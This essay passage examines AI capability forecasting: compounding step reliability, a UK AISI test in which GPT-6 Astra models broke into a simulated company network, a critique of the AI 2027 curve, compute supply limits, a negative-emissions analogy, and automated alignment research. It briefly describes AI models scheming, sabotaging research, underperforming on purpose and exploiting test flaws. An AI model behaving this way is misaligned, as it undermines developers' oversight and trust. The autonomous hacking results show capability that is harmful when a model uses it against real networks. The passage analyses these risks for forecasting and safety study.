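All three columns describe the same improvement. Testing single steps shows scores rising slightly, from 95 to 99.9 percent, while testing only the 100-step task shows the AI going from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding. The last column, which works like METR's time horizon, grows in proportion as mistakes become rarer.

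The jump can be sudden as well as large. If the error rate per step starts at 5 percent and halves every six months, success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6 percent to 8, 28 and then 53 percent over a year and a half. An evaluator who tested only at the start and end of that period would see a single large jump.

Real agents can also notice mistakes and try again, which makes the effect stronger. If an AI that is 95 percent reliable on each step can detect every failure and retry the step once, its reliability per step rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6 to 78 percent. Learning to check its work would be a modest advance by most measures, but it would make a nearly useless agent fairly dependable.

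The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and are equally hard. When one step is much harder than the rest, success depends mainly on that step. An AI that cannot do that step fails every time, however good it is at the other steps.

### An attack on a simulated company

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that look like a discontinuity. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports attacks on a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI had built. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months designing, building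 and securing the network, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

The models started on a computer with access to the network but no passwords for it. They had to take control of the section that held the company's research by recovering an encoded form of its administrator's password. AISI gave them only this objective and planted no weakness for them to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

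Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had disabled the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with hacking. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords was off because it didn't work well with the simulation software. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

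The result appears to fail the first of DeepMind's tests for a tolerable surprise, because AI went from complete failure at a task to reliable success between one tested model and the next. But this alone does not prove a break in underlying ability, because the test records only whether the whole attack worked. The security company Irregular tested two of the same models on challenges of graded difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. These gains are large, but much smaller than a change from complete failure to reliable success.

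The result also depends on how much computing the testers allow. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on an earlier, weaker network, its performance kept rising up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The median successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens. Astra would probably have failed in most or all of its runs with a limit of 10 million, which AISI applied to some older models on the earlier network.

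Easier tests also produced intermediate results. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the earlier network in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. It also reported that the length of hacking task AI completes 80 percent of the time had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both models were well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models had solved nearly all of its longest tasks.

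Compounding alone is not a fully satisfying explanation either. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even at 76 percent, if GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 5 percent, errors per step must have fallen about elevenfold, however many steps the attack has. That would be a large drop for one generation. GPT-5.6 Sol may instead have lacked a single essential skill. AISI reports that the newer models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks. Deciding whether this was a discontinuity in DeepMind's sense would also require knowing how much more compute and research went into GPT-6 Astra.

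A company with a similar network has less reason to care whether the skills behind the attack improved smoothly. Either way, its defences held against one model and would have failed against the next, since even gradual improvement can cross the threshold at which they fail. A takeoff model that reports only AI capability omits the step from capability to harm.

### A curve that reaches infinity

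The choice of curve can also make a forecast too dramatic. In 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the timelines model behind AI 2027, the scenario the AI Futures Project had published that April, and argued that one of the model's curves produced an explosion within a few years almost regardless of the data.

In that curve, the time horizon doubles after 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The lengths of the doublings form a geometric series, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If the horizon starts at $H_0$, the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, the horizon after time $t$ is

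$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative, so $H$ becomes infinite when $t = T_0/\alpha$. With the model's central values, this happens after 45 months. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 24 hours at the halfway point and about five years of full-time work after 36 months. After 45 months, the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as lengths of time.

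The date when the horizon becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon, $H_0$. An AI that could initially do only a billionth of a second of human work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. One reader ran the full simulation, which mixes several curves, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for an AI that outperforms human coders was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The equation guarantees a breakthrough regardless of the data, just as the S-curve in METR's model rules out full automation.

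The forecasters gave this curve and an exponential curve weights of about 40 percent each. But the model also assumed that AI was speeding up research and applied that speed-up to both curves, so the "exponential" curve bent upward too. When titotal extended the speed-up to earlier years, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was more than 50 percent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by only 3 to 30 percent.

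The most damaging part of the critique compared two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that fit METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters could not choose between the curves from the data alone, so they had to rely on their own judgement.

Eli Lifland accepted several of these criticisms. He removed an argument that titotal had shown supported the opposite conclusion, and an updated version treated the 10 percent as uncertain instead of fixed. He also agreed that a widely shared graph, which others had presented as AI 2027's prediction, did not represent the model's output. He still disagreed about method. The forecasters preferred a second model, which began with scores on a test of AI research skills, but titotal pointed out that it later used the same kind of time-horizon curve.

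One of the forecasters replied to the broader criticism that the project assumes an explosion, saying that a substantial share of its simulations contain none and that superintelligence arrives after 2100 in at least a tenth of them. This is a fair defense of the forecast as a whole, but not of the particular curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive $\alpha$. The rebuilt model of December 2025 still assumes by default that doublings get easier, but users can choose an exponential curve or a slower one.

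Later measurements have not settled the dispute. By May 2026, AISI calculated from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.0 to 4.2 months since late 2024, depending on whether it included Mythos Preview. That rate is consistent with steady exponential growth, but also with the AI 2027 curve, which averages one doubling every 4.0 months over its first 13 months, before any allowance for AI speeding up research. The two curves separate clearly only later, after the doubling times in AI 2027 have shortened further.

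## Uninterrupted supplies of chips, power, data and money

Curves that predict AI capability from computing power depend on a forecast of computing power, which forecasters usually make by extending recent growth. This assumes that chip factories, power companies and investors will deliver more every year. If they don't, AI will probably improve more slowly than the model predicts, so the predicted dates will usually be too early. But supply can return after an interruption, and progress may then be more abrupt than a smooth curve would predict.

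### How a compute forecast is built

A forecaster can estimate physical computing power by multiplying a company's spending by the amount each dollar buys, or by multiplying the number of chips factories make by the performance of each chip. Takeoff models then multiply this estimate by algorithmic efficiency.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, bases his forecast on chip production. He measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies used widely in 2024. He expects performance for a given area of chip to grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with the historical trend, and the total area produced to grow 1.65-fold. Fast memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor limit production. Dean expects capacity in both to double yearly, then lowers the rate because newer designs are harder to make. Multiplying the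 growth in performance by the growth in area gives about 2.25-fold a year, which would take the world from 10 million H100 equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean also expects the leading AI company's share of the total to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power grows about 3.4-fold.

Small changes in these rates compound quickly. In the slower case below, which is invented, two of the three rates are a little lower.

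| Yearly growth | Dean's rates | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip area | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Chip area produced | 1.65 | 1.45 |
| Leading company's share | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| All three multiplied | 3.34 | 2.54 |
| Total growth over five years | 416-fold | 107-fold |

After five years, the company in the slower case has about a quarter of the computing power it would have had at Dean's rates. It needs another year and a half to reach that level.

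The company's share cannot keep growing 1.5-fold a year for long. Dean expects it to be 15 to 20 percent at the end of 2027, and at that rate it would pass 100 percent about four years later. He also expects a shortage of silicon wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. His forecast ends before either limit matters much, but anyone who extends the 3.4-fold rate into the 2030s ignores both.

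### What a smooth supply curve leaves out

A halt in Taiwanese chip production would do the most damage. Dean puts the market share of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, at about 90 percent. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that Anthropic told prospective investors how much of its capacity depends on a few chip and memory suppliers, most of them in East Asia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict in the Taiwan Strait would threaten the American AI industry. Companies would keep their existing chips, but replacing the lost production would be slow. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years. On Dean's smooth curve, the world's computing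 power grows about 26-fold in four years.

Export controls mainly affect who has the chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (the law firm Morrison Foerster, November 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). Chinese developers had been renting such chips abroad without importing them. Enforcement is imperfect. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about 3 billion dollars' worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A forecast of the world's total chip supply is a poor guide to a race between countries, because it could stay accurate while Chinese developers fell far behind.

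Dean calculates the demand for power from the number of chips, so a power shortage cannot reduce the number of chips. In his forecast, AI data centres need 9 gigawatts in 2024 and 62 in 2027. He checked whether this was plausible and found that the American share of this demand would be only about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. But a data centre needs power at a particular place and time, and Epoch AI notes that the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

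Training data could also run short. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that a model trained in 2026 with $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations might work best with 400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, many of them of poor quality. Developers can reuse the same text about five times with little loss, which would make the archive equivalent to 1,200 trillion tokens. If the best ratio of text to model size stays the same, the text required grows with the square root of training compute, so a run nine times larger would need the whole archive even with this reuse. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a ninefold increase takes less than a year and a half. Synthetic data, images and video may postpone the problem. The AI Futures Model has no separate term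 for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Partly for this reason, Eli Lifland's own forecast has later dates than the model's.

Finally, investors could stop paying. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further expansion would then depend on savings, lenders or shareholders, and lenders and shareholders can change their minds much faster than a factory can be built. Dean's forecast requires yearly spending on AI data centres to reach a trillion dollars in 2027. These failures could also happen together, since a war over Taiwan would presumably frighten investors as well as cut off the supply of chips.

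### How much a slowdown delays AI

The most detailed study of a slowdown is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that the scarce input to experiments is computing power, not researchers. Slower growth in computing power then does harm twice, because developers have less of it for training and also discover better algorithms more slowly. In the long run,

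$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $g_C$ is the growth rate of computing power and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ compares the benefit of more experiments with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If $g_C$ halves, so does $g_Y$.

A forecast that extrapolates algorithmic progress separately from computing power misses much of this effect. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. At that value, halving the growth of computing power would slow the time horizon's growth by about 26 percent, rather than 50 percent, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

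Whitfill and colleagues applied the equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

To test the equation, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a roughly constant rate across four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer, for example seven years instead of two for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability. They acknowledge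 that two families are thin evidence.

The assumption that researchers are not the constraint is open to more doubt. It rules out a software explosion, in which AI researchers improve AI rapidly without more chips, as the paper's abstract acknowledges. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little, since halving the growth of computing power still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent, but adding AI researchers could change much more. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concludes that there is a good chance limited computing power would not prevent one. More recent evidence partly supports his view. Lifland and colleagues report METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, research labour matters a good deal, and a chip shortage would delay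 AI by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

Other studies give a wide range of delays. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a company's computing power to add about a year between planning a project and using the result, as companies move from renting chips to building data centres and then factories. Investors also want to see returns before paying for the next step. Epoch AI's article calls GATE's optimal investment of 25 trillion dollars "dubious" for this reason, though Epoch AI built GATE. With these delays, a company with a trillion dollars' worth of computing power would appear around 2035 instead of 2030. That five-year delay is hard to reproduce, because growing from OpenAI's 15 billion dollars to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. At a year per step, the delay would be about two years, unless delays accumulate over several rounds of investment.

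When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, slower projected growth in computing power and staff made its forecast date for superhuman coding about a year later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) considers a deliberate slowdown in which companies shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

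Spending on computing power has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that it was rising about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. These figures do not contradict Whitfill and colleagues, whose slowdown begins in 2028.

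### Revenue as a test case

Someone who extrapolates revenue assumes all these supplies without mentioning any of them. If revenue starts at $R_0$ and grows by a factor $g$ each year, it reaches $R$ after

$$\frac{\ln(R/R_0)}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

The AI Futures Project projected that revenue would reach 100 trillion dollars, roughly the output of the world economy today, at the end of 2031. That date depends on revenue growing 4.1-fold a year from 20 billion dollars in December 2025. Threefold growth would move the date to 2033, and twofold growth to 2038.

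*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives two reasons for putting only partial weight on the method: revenue trends change all the time, and nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AI that can do almost everything. Daniel Kokotajlo said in advance that he would expect powerful AI sooner if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less than that.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Growth of 4.1-fold a year would have raised revenue by about 27 percent, or 13 billion dollars, over those two months.

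Two months of one company's revenue are weak evidence about a six-year trend. Customers may have moved to a competitor, leaving the industry's total unchanged. OpenAI may also have lacked the chips to serve more of them, since Epoch AI found in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The way partner sales are counted matters more than the missing growth. Axios (October 2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that an earlier figure of $70 billion had counted those sales in full. If growth resumed at its old rate, the pause would delay the 2031 date by only two months.

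Growth over a full year is more informative. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year before. If OpenAI's revenue kept tripling each year from 50 billion dollars, it would reach 100 trillion in late 2033, compared with spring 2032 if it grew 4.1-fold each year. Kokotajlo's weak outcome looks unlikely, because OpenAI alone now earns two and a half times the 20 billion dollars from which the extrapolation began. But the extrapolation would fail in the same way if growth stopped in 2029, and the 2026 figures can't show whether it will.

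### When supply returns

An interruption in supply sounds like good news to someone worried about losing control of AI, because dangerous systems arrive later. The length of the delay depends on what accumulates during the interruption.

Gan considers a company that pauses research for one year while its stock of computing power keeps tripling annually. When research resumes, the company initially advances three times as fast as it would have at the same level of capability without the pause. A milestone that was a year away when the pause began arrives less than six months after the pause ends, so the pause delays it by less than six months and delays later milestones by even less.

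Whether this is dangerous depends on where the risk comes from. In Gan's model, part of the risk is state risk, which grows with the time spent at dangerous levels, so crossing those levels faster can remove more risk than the pause added. But a faster crossing also gives people less time to notice problems and respond. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement left computing power unused, a very fast takeoff could follow when the agreement ended. Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff would also be extremely fast if powerful AI took longer to invent, because so much computing power would have accumulated by then. In his own model, however, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur together.

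A halt in chip production doesn't build up a stock of unused hardware, but researchers can keep improving algorithms on the chips they have. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency normally grows about 3.5-fold a year, though their data are compatible with anything from 2-fold to 37-fold. If a two-year halt cut the growth rate in half, algorithms would still be 3.5 times as efficient at the end as at the start. Developers could use much of this gain during the halt, but methods that work only at a larger scale would have to wait for new chips, and companies could then apply them all at once. A smooth curve with a lower growth rate would match the average delay but omit the jump when the new chips arrive.

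### Cheaper access to existing abilities

Interrupting the supply of chips would not take away abilities that AI already has, and these are quickly becoming cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

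*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of how fast AI prices are falling, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies run at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors subsidising customers. If investment collapsed, prices could rise again.

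Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the trend. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, as Davidson's sources found, it grows only about 1.3-fold a year. Most of the fall must come from better software, smaller models and competition. A chip shortage would slow these but probably not stop them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models that run on a home computer are a year or less behind the best models.

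A forecast that tracks only the most capable system leaves out the spread of existing capabilities to more users as they get cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network cost $168. If the cost of hacking falls as fast as the cost of reaching a given test score, the same attack will cost about $13 after a year, even if nobody has trained a more capable model.

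## Relying on a future remedy: negative emissions and automated alignment research

A model can also be too reassuring if the modeller counts on falling prices for a technology that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. Most climate scenarios that keep warming below 2°C depend on negative emissions, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Many plans for advanced AI depend on automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on making later AI systems safe. In both cases, the good outcome requires the remedy to arrive on time, and a reader who sees only a temperature curve or a takeoff date can't tell that the outcome depends on this.

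### Why the cheapest scenario removes carbon late

A process-based climate model usually works with a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. If the budget covers the whole century, a tonne that stays in the ground in 2026 counts the same as a tonne that goes into the air in 2026 and comes out again in 2070. The costs differ, because the model discounts later spending. Removing a tonne for $R$ dollars in $n$ years is cheaper than avoiding one today for $M$ dollars if

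$$\frac{R}{(1+r)^n} < M$$

where $r$ is the discount rate. Suppose that avoiding a tonne today costs $100 and removing one in 44 years costs $200. The second figure is in the middle of the range that the IPCC's *CDR Factsheet* gives for machines that filter carbon dioxide directly from the air. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the removal costs about $23 in today's money, so the cheapest plan is to emit now and clean up later.

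| Discount rate | Cost today of a $200 removal in 44 years | Highest removal cost that still beats a $100 cut now |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23 | $856 |
| 3% | $54 | $367 |
| 2% | $84 | $239 |
| 1% | $129 | $155 |

Discounting is reasonable in itself, since $23 invested today at 5 percent would grow to $200 in 44 years. But nobody is setting aside $23 for each tonne they emit, and the model doesn't require them to. It also treats the removal as certain. If the removal had only a one-in-four chance of working, and the money was spent either way, the average cost per tonne removed would still be only $93. A planner who cared about average tonnes would still wait, despite a three-in-four chance that the carbon would stay in the air. Most of these models also lack a damage function, so they leave out any harm the carbon does between 2026 and 2070.

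In detailed climate models, the discount rate has a large effect on how much carbon is removed later. Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions*, report that these models use rates of around 5 to 6 percent. They ran one model 168 times with different carbon budgets, discount rates and removal technologies. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes and a 5 percent rate, emissions exceeded the budget by 46 percent, and the excess was removed later. At 2 percent, the excess was 16 percent, which meant about 300 billion tonnes less net removal. The lower rate also raised the carbon price needed in 2020 from 21 to 55 dollars a tonne and reduced the price in 2100 from 1,093 to 289 dollars.

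The discount rate matters much more when a model includes carbon removal. In the same runs, each percentage point added to the discount rate raised the overshoot by an amount equal to 1.6% of the carbon budget without removal technologies and 11.7% with two of them. A high discount rate favours delay in any model, but a long delay is compatible with the target only if the model assumes a later remedy.

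Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, found in two models that the amount of net carbon removal also depends to a large extent on how the modeller represents the target. A carbon budget that runs to 2100 allows emissions to exceed the budget and be removed later, whereas a budget that must hold until emissions reach net zero does not. Someone who varied only the cost of removal would not discover this effect, because the representation of the target is a structural assumption.

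DICE has no carbon budget, but it also assumes a future remedy by allowing emission cuts to exceed 100 percent from 2160. That is too late to affect this century's warming, so the assumption matters less in DICE than in the process-based models.

### How much removal the scenarios assumed

For negative emissions, modellers have relied most on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station or factory turns them into energy or fuel, and the operator captures and buries the carbon dioxide released.

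*Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) reports that 101 of the 116 IPCC scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C had global net emissions below zero in the second half of the century. In these scenarios, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) removed 2 to 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050. Over the whole century it often removed up to 1,000 billion tonnes, which roughly doubled the carbon budget. The modellers made the technology available and set its price, and the models then calculated how much of it to use by minimizing cost.

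Fuss and colleagues listed several reasons why the technology might disappoint, such as competition with food crops and a shortage of safe storage. A less obvious reason is that as removal lowers atmospheric carbon dioxide, the oceans and land can release some of what they absorbed earlier, so the world may have to remove more than the model estimates.

Two years later, the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made the best-known attack on this reliance in *The trouble with negative emissions* (2016). They pointed out that the scenarios typically devoted an area one to two times the size of India to growing fuel. Many scenarios had BECCS operating on a large scale by 2030, but only one large demonstration plant existed at the time. They added that many policymakers and academics did not realise how much removal the models assumed.

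Anderson and Peters's main argument concerns what happens if carbon removal doesn't work. If countries cut emissions slowly and removal then works, the world overshoots its temperature limit slightly and briefly. But if removal fails, warming heads towards something like the 4°C that people feared before the Paris Agreement, and poor communities that emitted little suffer most. Anderson and Peters called relying on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They wanted research on it to continue, but wanted governments to plan their emission cuts as if it would never work at scale.

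Climate scenarios still relied on negative emissions in the IPCC's 2022 assessment. Those likely to keep warming below 2°C removed a median of 328 billion tonnes of CO2 through BECCS between 2020 and 2100, about eight years of emissions at the mid-2010s rate. The 5th to 95th percentile range was 168 to 763 billion tonnes. The median was 252 billion tonnes for managed land, mainly new forests, and 29 billion for direct air capture. According to a correction to the chapter, *Cross-sectoral perspectives*, the land figure cannot be stated precisely because the models account for forests in different ways.

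### How much removal exists

*Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count. Planting and regrowing forests removes about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. All newer methods together removed about 2 million tonnes in 2025, a thousandth as much. BECCS contributed 0.51 million tonnes, down from 0.61 million in 2023, mainly because a plant in Illinois stopped injecting carbon dioxide for almost a year after its operators detected fluid moving in the storage reservoir.

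Even the figure of half a million tonnes may be too high, because it excludes the emissions from growing and processing the crops. All three working plants make ethanol, and Smith and colleagues cite one estimate that such a plant can cause 1.68 tonnes of emissions for every tonne it captures.

The IPCC's median scenario has BECCS removing 2.75 billion tonnes in 2050, about 5,400 times the 2025 amount. That would require growth of 41 percent a year for 25 years. The newer methods as a group grew by 36 percent a year between 2020 and 2025, which makes this rate more plausible. Net Zero Climate's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a summary of the report that contains the 2025 count, describes the scaling as "ambitious but achievable". But most of the recent growth came from biochar, a charcoal that farmers add to soil, while BECCS shrank.

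Company announcements have been a poor guide to actual removals. In the first edition of the same report, they implied that the newer methods would remove more than 11 million tonnes in 2025, over five times what those methods actually removed. A major cause of the shortfall was the delay of an American project to pipe carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants to North Dakota. Its construction is on hold until 2028 because of local opposition, which cost-minimising models leave out.

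### The modellers' reply

Modellers answer that critics misread the purpose of scenarios. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) states that scenarios "are not designed to be predictions of the future". A scenario shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, and one that relies heavily on carbon dioxide removal can be read as a warning about how much the world would need. Some removal is also hard to avoid, because nobody knows how to eliminate all emissions from farming, aviation and heavy industry. Fuss and colleagues report that scenarios without removal were all substantially more expensive.

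Modelling practice has also improved. For the 2026 scenarios, eight global modelling teams agreed to consider food security, biodiversity and realistic growth rates. In the most ambitious set, carbon removal makes up only about 16 percent of the total effort up to net zero, and emission cuts make up the rest.

Still, these scenarios have the newer methods removing 9 billion tonnes a year in 2100, more than 4,000 times the present amount. If countries delay their strongest efforts by ten years, removal rises to 16.7 billion tonnes a year and peak warming rises by about 0.15°C, but the temperature still returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The scenarios therefore make up for the delay mostly with more removal. The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* reports that in a scenario with very high overshoot, removal could take 20 to 40 percent of all spending on the energy system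 from 2050, a share it considers probably unsustainable.

In an exchange of letters reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), the physicist Klaus Lackner and colleagues objected that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that the promise of removal has delayed emission cuts. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes that others will do it. They also compared removal to a life-preserver, and said that throwing one to a drowning person is hardly a gamble. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent and promising to invent the life-preserver later.

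Their evidence was that scenarios without removal include much less fossil fuel use. This shows how the prospect of removal changes the output of a cost-minimising program, but governments are not such programs, and Lackner's explanation of their behaviour is at least as plausible. The philosopher Michel Bourban more cautiously calls the problem potential in *Overshoot and Recover?*. The case against the models is stronger than the case about politics because the assumption's effect on their output is easy to demonstrate.

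### The opposite error with solar power

The same class of models was far too pessimistic about solar power. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, and none exceeded 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year, or about 80 percent over the decade, compared with the 23 percent implied by the average projection. Modellers had often set a minimum cost for solar or limited how fast it could spread.

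A model can therefore be too optimistic about some technologies and too pessimistic about others. A critic who removed every unproven technology in 2010 would have removed solar, the one that worked. The two errors also reinforce each other. If a model overestimates the cost of solar, it also overestimates the cost of cutting emissions now, which makes removing carbon dioxide later look like a better deal than it is.

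Solar panels are small, identical and made by the million, so manufacturers get many chances to improve them and can measure each improvement in dollars per watt. A BECCS plant is large, takes years to build, and needs its own supply of crops and its own storage site. BECCS is therefore less likely to get cheaper the way solar did, though direct air capture might, since it can use smaller units.

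### AI systems that do the safety research

AI plans assume a future remedy mainly because human researchers may be too slow; discounting plays little part. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up, people working at their usual pace will have little time to make each new system safe. DeepMind's safety plan relies on AI for much of the safety work in that situation. Gan's assumption that the danger ends when takeoff does may rest on the same hope.

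*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is one of the most careful defences of the idea. Carlsmith adopts the alignment researcher Jan Leike's goal of an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Both call such an AI an "alignment MVP", after the minimum viable product that a start-up launches first.

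Carlsmith argues that developers should aim for an alignment MVP before a safe superintelligence. An alignment MVP is no harder to build, so if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build the MVP. It may also be the only feasible route, if people can build a trustworthy AI researcher but need its help with everything after that. Even if both routes would work, the one with fast and plentiful AI researchers should take less time. Developers of AI capabilities already expect to work this way, since hardly anyone imagines people designing a superintelligence without AI help.

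This is a good argument about what people could achieve, but it is less informative about what they are likely to get wrong. A company that mistakenly trusts its automated researchers may be worse off than one that knows it has none, because it will rely on their advice when it builds something more dangerous.

Carlsmith discusses at length how this approach could fail. An alignment MVP might not be enough, either because no amount of expert-level research would solve the problem or because the company gave it too little time, computing power or staff. He calls these practical shortages extremely serious and says he has no fancy answer to them. The company might also never get an alignment MVP, even if its AI had the necessary ability. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train on. The AI might also be scheming, which means deceiving its developers to gain power,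 and so could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform.

He expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of expert-level alignment research, so there would probably be a period before a disaster when somebody had an AI able to help. That is encouraging, but it also means that the remedy and the danger would arrive at about the same time. The argument doesn't establish how long the period would last, and in a fast takeoff it could be a few weeks.

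### Checking alignment research

Even an AI with no hidden aims can produce bad research if nobody can tell that it is bad. The AI may tell evaluators what they already believe, or exploit a flaw in a test. People may also not know how to judge its work.

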